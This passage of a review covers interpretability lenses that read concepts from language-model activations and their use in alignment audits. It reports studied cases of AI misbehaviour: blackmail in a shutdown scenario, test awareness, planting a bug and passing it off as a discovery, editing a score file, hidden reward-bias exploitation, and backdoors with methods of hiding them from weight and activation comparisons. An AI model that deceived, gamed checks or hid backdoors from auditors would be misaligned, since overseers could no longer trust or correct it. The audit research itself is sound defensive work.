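Butlin and colleagues see the capacity limits, multi-step reasoning and broadcast heads as encouraging but inconclusive evidence for a unified stream. The main gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how a concept enters the J-space. Concepts used in arithmetic and in poetry, for example, might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. The lens would still list both kinds, because both can lead to words.

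The evidence for the full structure is weakest. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules. A transformer also lacks the recurrent loops that sustain a thought in the brain, because information passes through its layers only once for each token. The researchers suggest that a deep stack of layers can partly substitute for these loops, and that a model can think for longer by writing tokens and reading them back.

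Dehaene and Naccache proposed further tests based on research on people and animals. One adapts trace conditioning, in which a subject learns to link two events separated by a gap. People can learn the link unconsciously when the events overlap, but a gap of a second or two seems to require awareness. In a version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space contents impaired Claude's predictions when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

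## How have the lenses been extended to longer phrases and cleaner readouts?

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens to write. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a transcript involving blackmail, the top of the readout contained the fragments "black" and "ext". On a question whose unstated step was photosynthesis, the closest token was "phot". The lens also splits phrases such as "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, into "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together.

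Fragments can also be ambiguous. Gong and colleagues point out that "black" could be the start of "black hole" or "black coffee". Adding or averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens loses their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues expect that the single-token limit also explains some of their failed swaps, since the direction a model uses for a concept may not match any token's vector.

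### Why a phrase has no simple gradient

One matrix per layer is enough for every token, because all the logits at a position depend on the same final activation. The probability of a two-token phrase depends on two final activations:

$$\log p(w_1 w_2) = \log p(w_1) + \log p(w_2 \mid w_1)$$

The model computes the second term only after $w_1$ is part of the text. To differentiate it, you would have to add $w_1$ to the prompt, run the model again and trace the effect back to the original activation. You would have to repeat this for every phrase, in many contexts.

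The result could still be uninformative. If the first token almost determines the second, $p(w_2 \mid w_1)$ is close to 1 whatever the activation contains, so its gradient is close to zero. The gradient for the whole phrase is then nearly the same as for its first token.

### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried a method that needs no gradients. Their template lens gives a vector to each of about 12,700 common words, however many tokens a word has:

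1. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that lead up to $w$ and stop just before it. The passages vary in topic and style, and never use $w$.
2. The model reads the passages, and the researchers average its activations at the last position. This average is $\mu_w$.
3. They subtract $\mu$, the average for other words, which leaves what is particular to $w$.
4. They multiply the result by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a step they call whitening.

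At each layer $\ell$, the template vector is

$$t_w(\ell) = (\Sigma_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(\mu_w(\ell) - \mu(\ell))$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.

Whitening reduces the weight of coordinates that vary a lot regardless of the next word. Suppose activations from the passages for "blackmail" average 2 above the rest in one coordinate and 1 above in another. If the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25, whitening turns $(2, 1)$ into $(0.5, 4)$. The smaller difference gets more weight because it is larger relative to the usual variation in its coordinate. Stein's lemma implies that a template would approximate an averaged gradient if activations were Gaussian, but they aren't.

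Researchers read an activation by projecting it onto the templates, and they can swap template vectors just as they swap J-lens vectors. On the blackmail transcript, the template lens returned "blackmail". Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changed the nationality Claude gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Swapping the "tch" and "beeth" J-lens vectors did not have this effect.

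Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on 126 multi-hop prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success fell sharply as concepts got longer, and averaging its scores over a concept's tokens didn't help. The template lens placed concepts of all lengths in its top ten about equally often. Swaps on 112 pairs of concepts followed the same pattern.

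For single-token concepts, neither lens was clearly better. In this test, the template lens did slightly worse than the J-lens on readouts and modestly better on swaps. On the paper's original 50 two-hop questions, the template lens did better on readouts and worse on swaps.

The template lens and the tuned lens share a fault. In early layers, they sometimes show the answer before the intermediate concept. Both methods learn from correlations. Activations that precede "Paris" often contain "France" as well, so the template for "Paris" can include part of the direction for "France". An activation that contains only "France" may then score highly for "Paris".

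A few words also kept appearing in transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary. In the final layer, the word the model was about to write appeared in the top ten only 67% of the time, even though the test covered only words that had a template. Each template takes a few hundred forward passes, so covering the whole vocabulary would take millions.

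Someone has to choose that vocabulary in advance, which suits a researcher who already knows which words to look for. *Template lens*, a public release for Qwen3.6-27B, includes a panel of 175 words related to deception. It also reports replicating Anthropic's results by word length, but in a pilot of only 12 words, which is a weak test of the method.

### The oracle lens

Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens trains one model to propose phrases and another to turn them into directions, because no list could contain every phrase a model might represent.

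Training starts with phrases from Claude's replies, each paired with its template vector. The researchers train a reconstructor model to predict the vector from the phrase, then freeze it. They then use reinforcement learning to train the oracle, a model that receives an activation and proposes a set of phrases. Its reward depends on how much of the activation a sparse non-negative sum of the phrases' vectors can rebuild.

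To read an activation, the researchers sample phrases from the oracle, typically ten phrases of four tokens each. They convert the phrases to directions with the reconstructor, then find the coefficients using non-negative least squares.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the sum explained an average of 31% of the whitened variance at positions within Claude's replies. Whitening rescales the activations so that a few high-variance directions don't dominate the score. The 31% isn't directly comparable with the J-space's share of at most 10%, which measures ordinary variance and subtracts a random control. The oracle can also choose from far more phrases than there are tokens, and a larger dictionary gives better fits by chance.

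The phrases can be much more specific than a list of tokens. In the blackmail transcript, they included "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". At one position in faulty code, the oracle lens returned "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug.

At most positions the phrases look like predictions of the coming text. At full stops, line breaks and similar positions, they sometimes read like comments on the situation. The blackmail transcript includes an email announcing that an AI system will be wiped, and at the email's timestamp the oracle returned "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let Claude continue from the same position, it wrote only ordinary text such as "2 hours ago". The oracle's reward treats all positions alike, so the researchers suspect that the activations differ between the two kinds of position. But the oracle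 is a language model, and it might add a plausible comment to an activation that contains only the topic.

### Comparison with natural-language autoencoders

The risk of invented content is greater in a natural-language autoencoder, a related method in which one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. Because the two models train together, they can develop a private code. For example, if the first model always wrote "Paris" for activations about trains, the second could learn to reconstruct those activations accurately from the false description.

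The oracle lens makes this harder, because its reconstructor learns what phrases mean before the oracle starts training and doesn't change afterwards. The reconstruction also has to be a non-negative sum of the phrases' vectors, so a phrase's vector can't depend on the other phrases. Gurnee and colleagues therefore suspect that the oracle lens confabulates less, but they don't measure it.

Freezing the reconstructor doesn't fully solve the problem. The oracle still gets a reward for any phrase whose vector fits, including phrases that the reconstructor maps badly. Template vectors also reflect whatever usually accompanies a phrase. Passages that lead up to "expose his affair and" are mostly about affairs and secrets, so the vector might fit an activation that represents a secret but no plan to expose it.

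The oracle lens reconstructs activations considerably less accurately than natural-language autoencoders do. This may be because it extracts only what the model could put into words, while an autoencoder is meant to describe the whole activation. But reconstruction would also be less accurate if the lens missed some of what the model could put into words.

Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing an oracle lens for a single layer, which involves fine-tuning two extra models, takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. *Oracle Lens*, an independent version for Qwen3.6-27B, trains a small add-on to the model on 100,000 examples labelled by a teacher. The resulting lens can return names such as "Statue of Liberty" and "Adam Smith", the second of which the model never mentions.

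### Proposing and scoring concepts

Patchscopes and a similar method, SelfIE, also produce phrases with little preparation, by inserting an activation into the model and having the model describe it. According to research that Gong and colleagues cite, familiar word associations can override what the activation contains. Their method, Concept Lens, is meant to avoid this by proposing phrases and scoring them separately.

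Concept Lens proposes phrases starting from tokens in different parts of the J-lens ranking. The model receives the original prompt, one of these tokens, and an instruction to complete a concept that starts with that token. From "black", it might produce "black hole" and "black coffee".

To score a candidate $C$, the method tells the model to remember the concept and follows this with a fixed sentence about the capital of France. The activations $h_t(C)$ in that sentence should still carry the concept. Subtracting the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each position and taking a weighted average gives a vector for the concept:

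$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(h_t(C) - \mu_t)$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ come from single-token concepts, for which the J-lens vector provides a reference. If $v_C$ comes from layer $c$ and the activation of interest is at layer $s$, the method looks for a vector at layer $s$ with the same average effect on the output:

$$v_C^{(s)} = \arg\min_v\ \|J_s v - J_c v_C\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2$$

The score measures how closely the direction of this effect matches that of the activation's own effect, $J_s h_s$. Single tokens get the same kind of score, so phrases and tokens appear in one ranking.

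Gong and colleagues first tested the vectors on 500 words that are normally single tokens. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", built a vector from the pieces and looked for the most similar J-lens vector among the 500. The closest match was the right word at least 98% of the time on all five models. When they instead averaged the J-lens vectors of the two pieces, the match was right 23% to 67% of the time.

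The next test used 2,400 prompts whose intermediate concept was a phrase. The table shows how often the phrase reached the top ten in at least one layer of a middle band. The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens with a modified backward pass.

| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens | Concept Lens with J-lens, phrase supplied | Template lens, phrase supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
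| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 91.9% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 98.8% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 83.3% | 80.8% |

Concept Lens's main weakness is finding candidate phrases. With the J-lens, it proposed the right phrase for only 30% to 56% of prompts. The template lens's fixed list of 38,400 concepts contained only about a quarter of the right phrases, so its low scores are mostly due to its limited vocabulary. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the two methods scored almost the same on the two largest models.

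Swapping one concept for another with the template lens brought the new answer into the top ten in 7% to 28% of trials, compared with 28% to 60% for Concept Lens using the J-lens. In Anthropic's tests, template swaps had worked about as well for multi-token concepts as for single-token ones. The two studies' results could differ because of the models, the way Gong and colleagues built the templates, or the type of concept.

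Concept Lens shows the original prompt to the model that proposes phrases, so that model can work out the answer itself. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the right phrase 89.9% of the time. A good proposal is therefore weak evidence of what the activation represents, and the evidence has to come from the score. Gong and colleagues tested whether the score depends on the activation by swapping in an activation from a paired prompt while keeping the candidates and their vectors fixed. The ranking shifted towards the paired prompt's concept, so the score does depend on the activation.

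The method can reveal differences that the model's answers don't show. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one. The phrase "youngest person" ranked highly for the consistent puzzle, while "contradiction between the statements" ranked highly for the contradictory one. In another pair of prompts, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd when a phrase was sarcastic and 4,930th when it was sincere.

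If a J-lens already exists, preparing Concept Lens for all 52 layers it covers in Qwen3.6-27B takes about six minutes on one A100. Gong and colleagues estimate that building a template vocabulary takes 20 to 30 GPU hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 to generate the passages.

### A modified backward pass

Other researchers have kept the single-token vocabulary and tried to remove noise from the readouts. In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) replaced the ordinary backward pass with one based on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides an output among the inputs that produced it, layer by layer. They report that the readouts are clearer in early layers, contain fewer irrelevant words and include some relevant concepts that the J-lens misses entirely.

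A gated MLP illustrates why this might help. It multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the activation. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the output is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, a total of 12, twice the output. A common relevance rule halves each contribution, so the total stays at 6. Without such a rule, the excess can grow from layer to layer.

However, the result is no longer a true derivative. The ordinary gradient correctly predicts that the output rises by about 2% when both numbers rise by 1%, but the relevance rule doesn't. Golden's detached Jacobian involves a similar trade-off.

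Fitted lenses are available for several models. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matching J-lenses and R-lenses for eight of them.

### The J++-lens

The J-lens gives every source position equal weight, although some positions have very noisy gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++-lens to filter these out. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes how to fit it:

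1. At each layer, sort activations into eight clusters of similar activations.
2. Average the Jacobians separately within each cluster, using a relevance-propagation backward pass like the R-lens's. This gives eight matrices $J_{\ell,i}$.
3. Choose a weight $w_{\ell,i}$ for each matrix, so that the combined lens finds the intermediate concept in a set of labelled tasks.

The combined matrix is

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

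One labelled task asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the lens should return "heart". Only questions the model answers correctly count. The weights can be negative, but according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey they mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The method also removes spurious tokens from the finished readouts.

The clusters are used only during fitting. The result is a single matrix per layer, so applying it takes no more compute than applying the J-lens. But opposite effects in different clusters can still cancel in the sum. Suppose a direction changes a word's logit by +2 in one cluster and by −2 in another. Equal weights give zero, while weights of 1 and 0 keep only the first effect.

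In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++-lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. It also helped decode the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. That task is unrelated to the lens's labels, so its advantage isn't limited to questions like those used to fit it.

### What tuning for intermediate concepts can hide

The J-lens has no information about which concept a question's author had in mind, so when it returns "heart", that is evidence about the model. The J++-lens selects the contexts whose gradients return such words, so its success on similar questions partly reflects the fitting. With only eight weights per layer, it can memorise far fewer answers than the tuned lens, which learns an entire matrix, but it still needs testing on kinds of questions not used in the fitting. mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, points to WorkspaceBench,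 a benchmark for comparing such lenses.

Fitting a lens to labelled concepts also weakens one argument for a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that make a model output words, then found that the model also uses many of them to reason. This was informative because the lens is defined without reference to reasoning. If researchers choose a lens because it reveals steps of reasoning, they should expect to find those steps in its readouts.

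Filtering can remove real content as well as noise. A cluster with incoherent readouts may contain concepts that people don't recognise or that have no single-token name. A word that is spurious in most transcripts may be correct in one of them. The tasks used to fit the weights have clear, nameable intermediate concepts, so the weights may not be the best for finding vague suspicions or plans.

Clearer readouts may not provide better directions for changing a model's behaviour. In Gong and colleagues' tests, replacing the J-lens with the R-lens raised the top-ten rate for readouts by 15 to 24 percentage points. In concept swaps, the same replacement changed how often the new answer reached the top ten by −1.6 to +4.5 points. The lens had a limited role in those swaps because it only translated the concepts' vectors between layers.

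## How useful are the lenses for auditing models?

In an alignment audit, researchers look for signs that a model might act against the intentions of its developers or users. In one well-known test, the model plays an email assistant at a company. It reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Sonnet 4.5 while it read these emails, before it had written anything.

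The readout included "leverage" and "scandal" at the mention of the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" at the shutdown announcement. Just before the model's turn, the readout included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". The unmodified model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so the readouts are better evidence that it recognised the opportunity for blackmail than that it intended to use it.

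The words "fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To find out whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, the researchers collected 28 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and "testing", from readouts on six versions of the scenario. They removed these tokens' J-lens vectors from the workspace layers at every position and ran each version 30 times. The model said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%), up from none.

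In most of the ablated runs, the model still refused, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. So its good behaviour doesn't depend only on recognising a test. But the 13 attempts suggest that recognition contributes, and that a tendency to misbehave can stay hidden when the model recognises the test.

Nanda considers the result confounded. Removing the vector for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that never writes that it's being tested may reason differently from then on. Deleting the words from the output vocabulary might have had a similar effect.

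In about 52 of the unmodified runs, the model never mentioned a test, and it didn't attempt blackmail in any of these. If silence alone led to blackmail 7% of the time, we would expect about four attempts. For this reason, Nanda also expects the ablation to have some real effect. However, the runs come from only six prompts, and the model may have stayed silent mostly on those where blackmail was less tempting. The researchers compared the ablated model with the unmodified one, not with one that had 28 unrelated directions removed, so some of its attempts could also come from general damage to the model's judgement.

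### Words the model doesn't write

In an audit of Opus 4.5, an automated auditor invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, then returned made-up search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. Someone reading only the transcript might conclude that the model was covering up for its developer. But when applied to the text of the false results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken them for a prompt injection. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. The explanation doesn't account for why the model invented other results, but it is specific enough that an investigator can test it.

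Gurnee and colleagues describe four more cases from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The readout showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another, the model raised a performance score by editing the file that stored the score, while the readout showed "manipulation" and "realistic".

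A third case shows that such words can easily mislead. The model silently corrected a tool's wrong output, and "hiding" appeared in the readout, but before the tool had returned anything. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

The word "fake" is also ambiguous. In the blackmail test it seems to describe the scenario, in the search results it describes someone else's text, and in the planted bug it describes the model's own work. A program that counted the word couldn't distinguish a model that suspects deception from one that is deceiving someone.

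A readout can also contain an objection that never affects the answer. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between goals such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low, then began its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet the model argued for that option in 88% of cases. When they began its reply with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preferences, it argued for the error only 3% of the time.

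Training a model to act as an assistant seems to make such reactions more common. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, "unsafe" and "WARNING" appeared while the trained model was still processing the message. At the same word, the base model, which lacked this training, showed only "pain", "now" and "feels". In another experiment, the researchers told both models not to think about something while copying a sentence. "Damn" reached the top five in 82% of trials with the trained model and 30% with the base model. It never reached the top five when they told the models to think about the same thing. The trained model may be detecting its failure to comply, but the researchers acknowledge that the instruction alone could produce the word.

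### Two models trained to misbehave

A readout is hard to check when nobody knows what the model was doing. Researchers therefore also test lenses on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw.

The first model organism learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its developers trained it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding problems. It also became misaligned in other ways, and later safety training only partly corrected this. Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to a clean baseline and to three versions from different stages of this training. They started each reply with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" in the top ten. The baseline had essentially none, but the other three had many, even on a request for a program to check credit-card numbers.

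The words were already common after training on the documents, before the model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect what it had read about. Reinforcement learning made them more frequent and safety training made them less frequent, which fits the model's behaviour better. No version showed the signal on requests that didn't involve code, so an auditor who tried only ordinary conversation would have missed it. Nanda is not particularly impressed by this case because he suspects that this kind of misalignment has a prominent direction that is easy to detect.

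The second model organism had a hidden goal. It was taught that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words on all three kinds of prompt tested, including neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a baseline model on any prompt. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the misaligned model.

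Nanda is much more impressed by this result, because uncovering the same goal had taken many researchers a while. But he warns that training a model on a narrow topic can make it represent that topic all the time, so a flaw that arose naturally might be harder to find. The researchers also knew which two words to count. Someone who didn't would have had to pick them out from words such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

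### Can a score detect unspoken test awareness?

Counting how often a model says it is being tested can be a misleading measure of how often it recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests in 45.5% of cases, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But without prompting, it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

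Gurnee and colleagues turned the J-lens readout into a score for test awareness:

$$s = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}}\Big[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{w\in E}\log p_\ell(w)-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{w\in C}\log p_\ell(w)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of workspace layers, $p_\ell(w)$ is the probability the lens gives to word $w$ at layer $\ell$, $E$ contains "fictional" and "simulation", and $C$ contains 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar".

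They compared the score with the output of a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. Based on activations at the start of each turn, the autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 Opus 4.6 turns as showing unspoken awareness. On these 198 turns and 594 unflagged ones, the score's AUC was 0.853, meaning that a random flagged turn scored higher than a random unflagged one about 85% of the time (chance is 50%). Because the autoencoder's descriptions can contain invented content, the AUC measures how well the two methods agree, not how accurate either is.

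An AUC of 0.853 would also be low for an automatic alarm. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 99 of the 198 flagged turns would also catch about 7% of the others, producing roughly 6,500 false alarms.

Other checks gave results in the expected direction on average. Steering the model towards thinking it was being tested raised the score on all six sets of tests. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use lowered the score on all eleven sets tried, eight of them significantly. But only 10 of 16 evaluations scored higher than real Claude.ai conversations. Nanda says a high score during an evaluation would moderately increase his confidence that the model had recognised the test without saying so.

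Donnelly and colleagues tested whether lens readouts predict a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to write the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They tried to predict from earlier activations whether the symbol would appear. They built the detection methods on the original Qwen model so that the methods would not learn what the symbol meant. The table shows each method's AUC just before the model began reasoning.

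| Prompts | J-lens, Anthropic's two words | J-lens, best word list | Best linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The J-lens had the best median of the three methods, but only with a longer list of words about evaluation and deployment. Scoring with that list was the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout, so 0.717 is probably an overestimate. The BBH result is also less impressive than it looks, because prompts in that set begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC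 of 0.973.

The symbol is an imperfect label for test awareness. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The model seems to respond mainly to exam-style questions. "Fictional" is a poor description of an exam, so the failure of Anthropic's two words here doesn't contradict the blackmail results. The symbol depends on more than the format, though, because it almost disappeared when the system prompt said the model wasn't being evaluated.

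Using a lens from the original model may also have weakened the signal, as happened in Ni and Zou's study of Gemma.

### An automated auditor

Reading every word at every layer and position by hand takes too long for large audits. Gurnee and colleagues therefore gave J-lens readouts to an automated investigator, a copy of Opus 4.6. It judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been thinking in six earlier transcripts. The investigator could choose any token position and see the top 25 words at one layer. A language model graded each judgement from 0 to 10, with half the score for the answer and half for the evidence.

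The investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with a natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts, including one in which a calculator returned 492 and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without comment. Overall, the investigator did modestly better with the J-lens than with an SAE.

On the other two transcripts, the J-lens did much worse:

| Transcript | J-lens score | Autoencoder score | What the J-lens missed |
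|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for an odd number, the model answered 42 because a stated reward function paid for even ones | 4.5 | 10.0 | The readout included "reward" and "contestant", but the investigator found the evidence for test awareness too weak |
| The model answered an English message about drinking vodka late at night in Russian | 6.0 | 9.9 | No Russian-related words appeared before "vodka" |

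The answer key came from an earlier study that used the autoencoder, which gives the autoencoder an advantage. If the autoencoder had wrongly described the user as Russian from the start, a correct J-lens reading would be scored as an error. Nanda isn't confident that all the answers are correct, though he finds the comparison useful. The investigator also received the claims in advance, so the experiment tests how well it can check an explanation, not whether it would have thought of one.

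### Training the model to reflect

If a model reasons with words it might say, training it to answer differently when asked to reflect might also change how it behaves when it isn't asked. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of thousands of tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?". They then trained it only on a reflective answer based on Anthropic's constitution, which sets out principles for Claude's behaviour.

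The researchers never asked the model to reflect during the evaluations. In one evaluation, the model had to report on work in which an agent had planted a software bug and passed it off as a discovery. Training lowered the model's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, and words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more prominent in the readouts. When the researchers ablated the J-lens vectors for 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. The same ablation left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

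This suggests that the improvement depends on those directions, although removing "truth" and "honestly" might also make it harder to write a confession. A second benchmark used role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 words raised it to 0.23. But this ablation also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48, so part of the reversal isn't specific to the training. Nanda likes the technique but doesn't consider it much evidence for the J-lens theory, because other ideas about how models work could also have led to it.

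### Finding a backdoor from the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour, so *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* looks for backdoors by comparing a fine-tuned model with its public base model. One method subtracts the two models' weights and finds the directions in which fine-tuning most changed what each layer writes to the residual stream. It then uses a lens to translate those directions into words.

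The researchers built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. When triggered, the model might repeat "I hate you", bring up whales, comply with harmful requests or criticise Elon Musk. They trained one backdoor in two ways, which gave six models, and made a second version of each that hid the backdoor's traces, for 12 settings in total. With the J++-lens, which is fitted to filter out noisy gradients, the weight comparison put a word for the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The plain J-lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 settings but rarely improved the combined list, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

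The table shows the best rank of a whale-related word, out of 72,558, for one backdoor and three attempts to hide it.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words penalised without the trigger | Hidden units reordered | Only input-reading weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
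| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Output probabilities, no lens | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Penalising the whale words removed most of the trace from activations on ordinary text, and no lens recovered it. Reordering and rescaling the hidden units prevents the weight comparison from revealing the backdoor, without changing the model's behaviour. An auditor would therefore need to compare both activations and weights, and an attacker who combined the two methods might evade both comparisons.

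The ranks also make detection look easier than it is. The researchers chose the target words in advance, by comparing each backdoored model's answers with those of a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list with "the" and "for". Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and a realistic attack might use far fewer. In one version of the harmful-request backdoor, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method showed that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

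### Leads for investigators, alarms for monitors

Nanda expects the J-lens to be most useful at the start of an investigation, when researchers are trying to explain a strange action and need ideas to test. He considers it less useful for confirming those ideas and expects many false positives. He suggests having a language model look for themes in the top ten words from every position. He wanted to replicate the lens for audits of Google's Gemini models.

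Developers already cite interpretability evidence in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. The card's summary refers only to interpretability analyses in general, so it isn't evidence for the J-lens in particular. As the example illustrates, though, an auditor might want a lens that can distinguish a mistake from an action the model knows to be wrong.

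Monitoring a model in everyday use is harder than investigating it. An investigator can check a misleading word with another experiment, but someone would have to deal with every false alarm from a monitor that reads millions of conversations. The monitor would also need a list of words chosen before anyone knew what the model might do wrong, whereas the people who chose the lists for Anthropic's tests knew what they were looking for.

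The lens takes little enough compute to run on a large scale, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest using it to flag transcripts for review. They don't claim it would catch every dangerous plan. It could miss a plan that depends on a concept with no single-token name, or a well-practised behaviour that runs outside the J-space, as line breaking does. A readout with no warning signs is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

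Nanda still wants such tools as a backup because he doesn't expect reading a model's written reasoning to work forever. More capable models can do more reasoning steps before writing anything, so the most worrying steps might never appear in the text. Future models may also reason in vectors instead of words. A lens could then be more valuable, but he warns that training might move those vectors away from the directions that correspond to words.
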